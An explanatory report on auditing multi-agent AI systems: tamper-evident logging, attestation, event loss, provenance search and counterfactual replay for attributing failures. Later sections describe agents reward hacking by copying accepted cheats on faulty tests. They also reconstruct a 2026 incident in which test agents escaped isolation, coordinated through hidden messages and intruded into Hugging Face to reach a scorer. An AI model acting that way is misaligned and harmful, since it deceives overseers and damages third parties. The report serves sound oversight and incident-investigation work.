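Suppose someone later changes the file name in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash gets 1b8e, which doesn't match the 7d20 stored in entries 2 and 3. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards, but the log would no longer end in 58f6.

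If entry 4 disappears, the first three entries still form a valid chain that ends in e93b. The auditor can't tell that there was a fourth entry unless someone saved a checkpoint elsewhere. A checkpoint made at 14:15 would record that the log had four entries and ended in 58f6, so the auditor could detect both the missing entry and a rewritten chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these defences on a log of 10,000 artificial events. They tried both editing and deleting the entry at each of ten positions, including the last two. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the very end. It also couldn't reveal when someone had made two versions of the log with the same beginning, since each version was a valid chain. Comparing the versions with published checkpoints revealed this every time.

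A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the logger wrote it. If entry 4 had recorded that C only read the instruction file, every hash would still match. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs, omitting a model reply in half of them and adding an invented sentence in the other half. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28.

### Who should hold the checkpoints

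A checkpoint stored beside the log adds little protection, because whoever can rewrite the log can probably rewrite the checkpoint too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that if a company runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the company.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to put a checkpoint, such as a public blockchain or a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough for a company's internal audits. A blockchain is worth using mainly when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on a third party to trust. For the sales report, locked storage that the security team controls would probably be enough.

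If a system records one event per second and makes a checkpoint every 100 events, up to 100 seconds of entries have no checkpoint yet. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, checkpoints at this rate for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, which is negligible next to the time a model call takes.

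A log can be protected against changes and still allow personal data to be deleted. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that authorises agents' tool calls and logs each decision. The service chains hashes of the sensitive content and stores the content itself separately, in encrypted form. A company can then erase a person's data without breaking the chain, and the log records the erasure as its own entry.

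### Proving one entry among a million

Checking the first entry of a million-entry chain against the final hash means recalculating all the later hashes. A Merkle tree requires much less computation. The logger hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, remains.

With four entries, the logger combines hashes 1 and 2 into hash 12, hashes 3 and 4 into hash 34, and those two into the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company gives an auditor the entry, hash 1 and hash 34. The auditor hashes entry 2, combines that hash with hash 1 to get hash 12, combines hash 12 with hash 34, and checks whether the result matches the published root.

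Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't have to see the content of any other entry, which is useful if the rest of the log contains private code.

*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) also describes consistency proofs, which show that the logger has only added entries since an older version of the tree. An auditor who kept yesterday's root can therefore check today's log without rereading it. The log's size is unlikely to be an obstacle. *Right to History* (2026), which applies Merkle trees to agents' actions, cites a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events and notes that a public log already protects billions of website certificates this way.

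### Proving which software wrote the log

In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that are only logged from those that are tamper-evident and those that are attested. Tamper-evidence, signing and attestation don't appear in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed. Some of these systems may still have such protections, but a company shouldn't assume so.

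Other projects from 2026 do make tampering detectable, including Agent Flight Recorder and aiAuthZ. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes another, which seals the record of a complete agent session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log. These methods protect entries after the logger writes them. An auditor may also want to know whether the logger was the program the company claims, or a modified copy that skipped certain events.

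Hardware attestation lets an auditor check whether the processor loaded the approved logger. The processor runs the logger in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the operating system can't access. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor hashes the code it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor compares this hash with that of the approved logger.

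*Airlock* (2026) applies attestation to an agent's activity log. Its logger runs in an attested virtual machine and records policy decisions, network connections, and every file an agent creates, renames or deletes. To save space, it summarises the reads and writes for each open file in one entry. It chains the entries, sends them in groups to a remote tamper-proof log, and keeps a signed receipt for each group. An auditor can verify which software wrote the entries and that nobody changed, reordered or removed them after they reached the remote log.

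*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an agent's own signed record to an aircraft crew's logbook, and attestation to the sealed flight recorder. In a small test, Sokolov tied the hash of an agent's result to a signed report on the machine's state. The check accepted a valid report and rejected three others: one with a different model measurement, one left over from an earlier run, and one paired with a forged result. The security chip was emulated in software, so the test shows only that the procedure works.

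Attestation moves some of the trust from the company to the hardware manufacturer. It also can't make a record complete, because an attested logger won't record the helper's deletion if the helper runs on a machine that the logger doesn't monitor.

### Records that disappear without tampering

Ordinary faults can leave gaps too. If events arrive faster than a monitor can save them, the buffer that holds them in memory fills up. *Ellipsis* (2022) reports that the buffer of Linux's audit subsystem filled quickly in a test and stayed nearly full for most of the run, so the subsystem lost new messages.

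The losses can be enormous. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, ran workloads with a known number of events, such as starting a program 50,000 times, and calculated

loss = 1 − recorded events / actual events.

A monitor that recorded 2,000 of the 50,000 starts would have lost 96%. All four tools that build provenance graphs lost 90% to 100% of events in most workloads. A fifth tool, eAudit, lost none, even though it monitored the most kinds of event. It saves a raw stream of events instead of building a graph, so it may be better to save the events first and build the graph later. Nitro also lost almost no events under conditions where other loggers lost 31% to 98%.

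These were stress tests, and an agent produces few events while waiting for a model's reply. But compiling a large program or running its tests can produce a burst of events, so the lost events may come mostly from the programs that an agent writes and runs.

A company could measure its own losses by running a small program that creates a known number of marked files during busy periods, then counting how many appear in the log. Other kinds of loss leave different signs:

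| Cause | Sign | What to save in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A full buffer | A gap in the sequence numbers | A number for each event, assigned before it enters the buffer |
| A crashed container | A start without an end, or children without a recorded parent | Regular "still running" entries, sent outside the container |
| A truncated payload | Text that stops in the middle of a command, or many entries of exactly the same length | The original length and a hash of the full text |
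| Sampling | Effects without recorded causes | The sampling rule and the number of entries left out |

If event 1041 is followed by event 1067, 25 events are missing. But if the logger numbers and chains events only after they leave the buffer, any events lost in the buffer will leave no gap in the numbers, and the chain will still verify.

A company may delete a container, an isolated environment with its own files, after a crash, along with any log inside. Truncation, where only part of a record is saved, is easier to overlook. If the harness saves only the first 4,000 characters of B's script, the missing part could include the line that makes the helper delete rows. A hash of the full script would let an investigator confirm that a copy found elsewhere is the right one.

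### Comparing two layers

Some losses leave no sign in the log. When SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, receives several tool calls in one model reply, it rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Each record looked complete, and they noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate ledger of model traffic, processes and file changes.

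Their method checks each record against the other. Anything that appears only in the ledger was left out by the harness, and anything that appears only in the harness's record was added or changed. With rules fixed before the runs, the method found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, before they adjusted the rules, it raised false alarms on 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model.

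The ledger needs to cover more than model traffic. In another experiment, the harness reported failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record, so its record matched what the model was told. The operating system's record of how each test process ended exposed all 11 cases. The model provider's stored copies of model calls can serve as a further check. In one set of runs, the copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly, and the company running the agents couldn't have altered those copies.

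For the sales report, the same method would compare the harness's tool calls with the processes that started, and the helper's connections with the database log. Agent libOS's completeness check looks for missing links within one runtime, so it could not detect an action outside that runtime.

Two independent records can also give a rough estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose the harness recorded 90 file edits, the operating system's monitor recorded 80, and 72 appear in both. The monitor caught 72 of the 90 edits the harness recorded, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all edits, there were 80 / 0.8 = 100 in total. The two records contain 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different edits, so about two are missing from both. This assumes the harness and the monitor miss edits independently. If both miss edits made on another machine, the true number is higher.

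Wang and colleagues found no agreed measure of how complete a trace is. They suggest testing tracing systems on runs where a reference harness records everything. Houssel and colleagues did something similar, using a known number of events.

An incomplete record can still settle some questions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a company that claims a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. One such email with no logged approval disproves the claim, provided the approval log is complete for the relevant period. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records include every such email.

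In the same example, the agent's signed log passes verification but lists three emails, while the mail server lists four. The fourth came from an account that a person could also have used, so the auditor can't say whether the agent sent it. The approval log for another email was lost when the company moved its storage. Yue Zhao and colleagues argue that the auditor should mark that email as undecidable and report the lost log as a separate finding. Likewise, if the operating system's record for 02:00 were missing, the investigator should report the missing record and not conclude that the helper never ran.

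## Finding which agent and which step caused an outcome

Even if the company's records of the sales report are complete and unaltered, an investigator still has to find the few events that led to the missing rows, perhaps among millions of others. The usual method is a backward search through a provenance graph, whose edges show what started, read or wrote what.

### Searching backwards from the deleted rows

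The search works like this:

1. Start at the deletion, which happened at 02:00:01.
2. Find everything with an edge into the deletion, and note the time of each edge.
3. Do the same for each thing found, but follow only edges from before the time noted for it.
4. Stop when there is nothing new to follow.

The search starts at the deletion and goes back to the helper's process, where it splits. One branch leads through the helper's file to B, and the other leads through the scheduler to C. Both end at Maria's request. The search doesn't reach the line that C added to A's instruction file, because the first session to read that line started after the deletion.

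Because the scheduler has read the entries for every other job on the machine, a search that reaches it also follows those entries and whatever wrote them. This is the same dependency explosion that affects label propagation.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MINOS*, use several cooperating language models to decide which branches to follow. Their system, Minos, repeats four steps:

1. A planner reads a summary of the findings so far and guesses what to look for next, such as the process that created a suspicious file.
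2. A second model turns the guess into a database query, but first counts the matching events. If there are more than 50, the planner has to narrow the query, for example to a shorter period.
3. For each event, one model argues that it belongs to the attack, another argues that it is innocent, and a third decides.
4. A memory model updates the summary and a list of the attack's stages.

Minos stops when the planner concludes that it has found how the attacker got in, when 20 rounds in a row add nothing, or after 75 rounds. The test used 14 attack scenarios from five public datasets, and an average of 24 edges belonged to each attack. Each search started from the attack's last malicious event.

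| Method | Share of the attack's edges found | Share of reported edges that were right | Edges reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minos | 92% | 64% | 35 |
| NoDoze, which looks for rare events | 72% | 14% | 129 |
| DepImpact, which scores events and passes the scores back along paths | 66% | 24% | 68 |
| One agent with the same tools as Minos | 40% | 15% | 120 |

The share of reported edges that were correct fell from 64% to 48% without counting first, to 51% without the debate between models, and to 28% without the list of stages. The list can also cause the search to stop too soon. In one attack with eight edges, Minos found only six because it overestimated how far back it had traced the attack.

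An average search with Minos took about 21 minutes, while NoDoze and DepImpact took seconds. Most of the models in Minos were copies of GPT-5.2, so newer models might do better.

Minos would need some changes before it could be used to investigate the sales report. Its list of stages comes from a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and nobody attacked the sales database. The chain of delegations from Maria to A, B and C would probably be a better guide. Even a perfect search would return only the events that could have contributed to the deletion, and wouldn't show whether the deletion would have happened without them.

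### The decisive error

Researchers who study failures in groups of agents usually look for the decisive error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, define it as the earliest action whose correction is enough to turn the failure into a success. In symbols, if a run fails and *t* is the number of a step, the decisive error is at

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which the run succeeds after someone corrects step *t* and lets the agents continue.

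In the sales report, suppose A told B to "clear out whatever slows the report down". At least three corrections might have saved the rows:

| Step | Possible correction | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's vague instruction | "Make the report faster without changing any data" | B writes a helper that only reads |
| B's script | Generate a helper that only reads | The nightly job has nothing to delete with |
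| C's schedule | Test the helper on a copy of the database first | C notices the missing rows and doesn't schedule the helper |

Each of these steps can qualify, and the rule of choosing the earliest one points to A. That rule is a convention, and an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat might gain more from requiring C to test programs before scheduling them, even though C acted last.

The answer also depends on what counts as success. If success means only that the rows survive, C doing nothing would be enough. If the report also has to get faster, doing nothing isn't a correction, and C's step qualifies only if a failed test leads someone to fix the helper.

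Sometimes correcting a single error is not enough to prevent the failure. If another agent had scheduled a second job that deleted the same rows, correcting B's script alone would not have saved them. In such cases, *DCFA* (2026) selects the error whose correction reduces the failure most. Runs with several errors seem to be common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that 81.1% of the 143 annotated agent runs in TRAIL, a 2025 collection, contained more than one marked error, and that the average was about four.

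### Finding the step by reading the transcript

The simplest way to look for the decisive error is to give a language model the transcript and ask which agent made the error and at which step. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on failed runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and step. It has 58 runs of a hand-built system and 126 runs of automatically generated ones. Models are scored on the share of runs in which they name the right agent (agent accuracy) and the right step (step accuracy). Agent accuracy is usually higher, since an agent may act many times in one run.

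The original study's best step accuracies were 25.5% on one set and 8.8% on the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tested more models, including AgenTracer-8B, a small model they had trained for the task. These are the results when the models did not know the correct answer to the agents' task:

| Model | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Automatic: agent | Automatic: step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
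| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 3% | 60% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 7% | 57% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 7% | 65% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 19% | 51% | 39% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 64% | 21% | 64% | 37% |

The special training helped a small model compete with much larger ones. But on the hand-built set, the small model beat Claude Sonnet 4 in step accuracy by one run out of 58, and on the automatic set it came second on both measures.

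By 2026, the best published step accuracies were 28% on the hand-built set and 52% on the automatic set, according to Naagarajan and Streif. Without reading the transcript, one can get 12% on the hand-built set by always naming the last step, and 16% on the automatic set by always naming the first.

Such rules do far better on other benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer service agents for an airline and a shop, and found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of failures. Most of these agents had given up. Their failures had no decisive step in the strict sense, so the label went to the point where the agent stopped. The researchers checked 596 failures by replay and found that only 66 (11.1%) contained a step that had made success impossible. The share ranged from 0% to 87% across agents and tasks. A model may therefore score well only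 because it has learned where the labels usually are.

*VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system that uses a model to decide whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. With GPT-5.2 Codex and an isolated environment for running code, AutoTriage's agreement with people was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.93.

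Identifying a mistake doesn't show that it caused the outcome. MAST, a 2025 study, sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds, based on 150 runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that one of these kinds, failure to check work properly, was also frequent in successful runs. If B skipped a test, that may have caused the deletion, or B may routinely skip tests without harm. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a finished transcript isn't enough to tell which is true, and that a causal claim requires rerunning the system with something changed.

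### Getting labels from reruns and planted errors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used reruns to label the training data for AgenTracer-8B. For each failed run, a model given the right answer went through the steps in order. At each step it proposed a small correction, and the agents continued from there. The researchers labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error. They also damaged one step in runs that had succeeded, so if a run then failed, they already knew which step was responsible. The two methods produced over 2,000 labelled failures.

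The reruns have a weakness, because agents can also succeed by luck. Suppose the real error is at step 21, and each earlier rerun has a 5% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the correction. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%,

so the label would land on an innocent step more often than not. A correction from a model that knows the answer might also give the agents a hint.

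Researchers who plant an error in a run already know which agent and step it affected, so they do not have to search for the cause of the failure. *Aegis* (2025) changes either what an agent reads or what it produces, and keeps the run only if it then fails. *Who&When Pro*, the much larger successor to Who&When, replays the successful part of a run exactly before planting the error. It contains 12,326 labelled failures from 26 benchmarks.

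A planted error can leave traces that a natural one wouldn't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one set of runs, the agents' written reasoning stopped at the planted error, so an investigator could find the error 99.7% of the time by picking the last step with any reasoning. An investigator wouldn't have that clue with B's script.

### What current models can repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels altogether. They give a model the transcript of a failed run and ask it for one step and one replacement action. They then restore the environment to its state just before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue, five times in all. As a control, they do the same with the agent's original action. The score is

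causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

As a control, Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps without correcting anything, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. A score based only on success would have credited the model for all of these successes.

The tasks take place in the simulated office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. When seven models, including Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, rewrote the email, the agent succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five with the original email (a score of +80 points). Claude Fable 5.1 made the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, which raised its successes from none to three out of five (+60). Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund, which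 lowered the agent's success rate (−60).

Across 62 failures, the average scores of 13 models ranged from +32.3 to +51.3 points:

| Model | Causal repair | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7 | +51.3 | +40 to +63 |
| Kimi K3 | +48.4 | +38 to +59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +48.4 | +37 to +60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +35 to +55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +42.9 | +33 to +53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +42.9 | +32 to +54 |
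| Claude Fable 5.1 | +36.1 | +26 to +47 |

The models' ranking means little because no two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At that setting, the smallest of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, improved from +32.3 to +47.4.

The test shows that current models can often find a useful correction, at least in a small simulated office with one agent at a time. The agents were mostly small models, and the test included only failures that they repeated reliably. Whether this would work for a chain like A, B and C, with programs that run overnight, is still unknown.

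The step where a correction works also isn't necessarily the step where the first mistake happened. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can fix the outcome. When Canale and Soulis instead scored models by how often they chose the same step as the other models, GPT-6 Astra came first and Grok 4.7 third. Agreeing with other models on where a run went wrong is evidently a different skill from fixing it.

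### What a replay needs

To rerun the sales report from the moment A instructed B, the company would need the saved prompts, files, tool results and model settings. It would also have to restore the running processes, the database as it was that afternoon, the clock and the state of any random number generator.

The database is the most obvious problem. On the second day, the 4,000 rows are gone, so a rerun against the live database would find nothing to delete. The company would have to restore a backup into an isolated copy, which also stops the rerun from doing new damage. The clock matters too, because the helper deletes rows older than two years, so a rerun a month later would choose different rows.

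Saved replies can replace an outside service as long as the agents repeat their original requests. If a correction makes an agent send a new request, there will be no saved reply for it.

Randomness is easier to overlook when replaying a run. A program's "random" numbers normally come from a fixed sequence, and the program keeps track of its place in that sequence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the place in the random sequence, and restoring that place removed every difference. Checking that two replays match each other is therefore not enough, since both can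 differ from the original run in the same way. Checking only the final results would also have missed the problem, because they were the same in every case.

That experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model. With a hosted model, exact replay is usually impossible, so the company needs many reruns.

If an investigator corrects C's transcript so that B seems to have built a safe helper, but leaves the dangerous one on the disk, C is in a situation that could never have occurred. To learn the full effect of B's script, the investigator has to go back to before B wrote it, or replace both the helper and the report about it.

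### From reruns to a probability

Suppose the company manages all this and, for each step, reruns the work 20 times with the step unchanged and 20 times with it corrected. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | Rows deleted with the original step | Rows deleted with the corrected step | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's instruction | 12 of 20 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 45 points |
| B's script | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 90 points |
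| C's schedule | 20 of 20 (100%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 90 points |

The runs in the middle columns start from different points in the work. After A's instruction, B can still choose to write a safe helper, and it does so in 8 of the 20 runs. Once C has scheduled the dangerous helper, the outcome is fixed. In the two runs where a deletion followed a corrected schedule, A started another agent to schedule the helper anyway.

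A's vague wording raised the chance of a deletion from 15% to 60%. This gives an estimate of how likely it is that the wording caused a deletion that did happen:

(60 − 15) / 60 = 75%.

Fifteen of every 60 deletions under the vague wording would probably have happened under the clear wording too. This estimate holds only if the clear wording never causes a deletion that the vague wording would have avoided.

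With only 20 runs of each kind, the uncertainty is large. The standard error of the 45-point difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) = 0.136, or 13.6 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about 18 to 72 points. With 100 runs of each kind and the same rates, it would shrink to about 33 to 57. Five runs of each kind, as in *ReplayRCA*, would say very little about a single failure, which is why that study averages over 62 of them.

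The same calculation gives 100% for B's script and 90% for C's schedule. With A's 75%, these add up to 265%, because the deletion usually needed all three steps. The figures therefore can't serve as shares of the blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the credit with Shapley values, which average the effect of correcting each step over every possible order of corrections. If the deletion needed all three errors, each would get exactly a third. However, tests of the method have so far used only artificial examples with known causes, and a company may have good reasons to hold one agent's designer more responsible than another's.

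### When one agent influences another

An agent can also affect other agents without instructing them, if they see its work. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating.

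In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents never did. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That gap is not an exact measure of influence. Vaid chose where the first cheater went, but after that, the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour. Agents in later rounds had more cheating neighbours, but they had also seen more honest code fail, which by itself makes cheating more likely. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

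The cleaner evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid changed one thing and kept the rest the same. Agents saw a record of their teammates' work that contained either no cheats or one cheat marked "accepted":

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Both the label and the code influenced whether agents copied the cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

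Suppose an investigator has the trace of a single GPT-5.6 Luna agent that opened the record, saw an accepted cheat and then cheated. By the same calculation as for A's wording, the chance that the teammate's cheat made the difference is (96 − 44) / 96, or about 54%, even though the trace looks like an obvious case of copying. For GPT-4.1, the chance would be about 90%. The two traces could look identical, and neither shows what the agent would have done with an empty record.

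Comparing the code might not help either, because in the experiment where Vaid checked this, every agent that cheated wrote its own version of the cheat. The agents often mentioned in their written reasoning that the team had accepted the cheat, but Vaid treats the experiments as stronger evidence.

Researchers can attribute a real difference between groups to the wrong cause. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while agents in teams cheated 33% of the time in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The difference appears to come from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did.

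A single trace can settle some questions about influence. If C's command includes a long random file name that appears only in a message from B, C almost certainly got the name from B. To find out whether C would have scheduled some version of the helper without that message, the company would have to rerun C many times with the message and many times without it.

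## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to work out how hundreds of agents had influenced one another, and they couldn't rerun the model behind most of them. The agents were taking an OpenAI security test. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

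The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to attack a program through one particular flaw. Some of its tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from this group. A task in the group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one outside it. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass, and found the package store and signs of other agents using it.

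Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Who held which evidence

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the record. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's offices, and outside analysts worked from public information.

| Investigators | Evidence | Main gap |
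| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Its own server logs, and some of the agents' logs from a sandbox outside both companies | The agents' instructions and their messages to one another |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, the package store and its own security alerts | Logs from inside Hugging Face |
| METR and Redwood Research | Copies of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Direct access to OpenAI's systems and to the main model |
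| Outside analysts | Files that the agents left in public repositories | Almost everything that happened elsewhere |

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The agents were working from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. It then matched the commands in them with records from its own servers.

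Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) presents the resulting timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which counts about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. This total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the real number is probably higher. The agents didn't reach Hugging Face's production workers until 11 July, so the company's own logs would have missed most of the first two days. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to this account, so the two companies' versions are not fully independent.

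The outside analysts had much less evidence. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, which the security company HiddenLayer also appears to have published, describes how analysts found two public repositories where agents had stored files. The analysts listed 544 items and retrieved 510. The upload times covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and only some of the activity in those nine hours passed through the two repositories. For that period, the analysts could reconstruct part of the operation command by command. Other outsiders later found some of the agents' scripts in a public dataset of automatically collected information about Hugging Face's repositories.

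### One agent or seven hundred

The summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 700 agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the report of the METR and Redwood investigation. Commands from many agents passed through the same outside sandbox, so Hugging Face probably had difficulty telling the agents apart.

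The figure of 700 also depends on what counted as taking part. The investigators had a language model search each transcript for attacks on Hugging Face or activity that clearly supported those attacks, such as looking for leaked Hugging Face passwords. Some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly. The investigators give no error rate for this count.

The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had AI analysts label the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The analysts listed access to the scorer or information about it as a reason for 97 agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts for 89. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and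 solutions or attempts for roughly 30%.

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI had the same transcripts, but its report describes the agents as looking for solutions, so better evidence narrowed the question of motive in this case without settling it.

### How the two companies found the connection

The companies investigated separately for several days:

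- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said that it didn't know which model was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity connected with the package store. OpenAI linked the activity to ExploitGym but not to Hugging Face.
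- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models had been involved.

Both companies learned on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same event. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because someone had used them in the attack.

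A credential can pass between several parties, so a matching credential suggests a link but does not prove it. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found two more items from OpenAI's: the network name of OpenAI's package store and the agents' account with the outside storage service. It is very unlikely that all three matched by coincidence.

OpenAI doesn't say in its report when Hugging Face first noticed the network name. If someone there had recognised it as OpenAI's during the intrusion, a phone call might have connected the two investigations a week earlier.

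### Matching messages with agents

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August. They worked from both the messages in the package store and the transcripts of the agents that used it.

The relevant part of the store contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these had names that began with a prefix the agents used for messages. Most were fragments, because the agents split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries. After putting the fragments together, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the amount of communication by a factor of about 17.

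To trace a message, an AI analyst searched the transcripts for the tool call that wrote it. The investigators also checked which agents had read it and what those agents did next. Each match linked a writer to a reader, as in the general graphs that represent shared files. The agents hadn't started one another, so even perfect trace context would not have recorded this cooperation.

These links revealed a structure that nobody had designed. One agent took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which passed the work on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received an assignment that led back to this agent. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

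The agents had named themselves, and at first the investigators couldn't tell whether a name in the messages always referred to the same agent. They mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project. They needed a nearly complete set of transcripts to confirm that a name usually referred to only one agent.

For a broader picture, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read. This produced about 110,000 seemingly different messages, well above the number in the store. Some were duplicates, but the investigators think more were messages the agents had tried and failed to post. In Soei, Khan and Kumar K S avoided counting failed attempts by including an edit only if the log showed it had succeeded.

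### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts contained approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover them all in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example after asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between by counting transcript entries.

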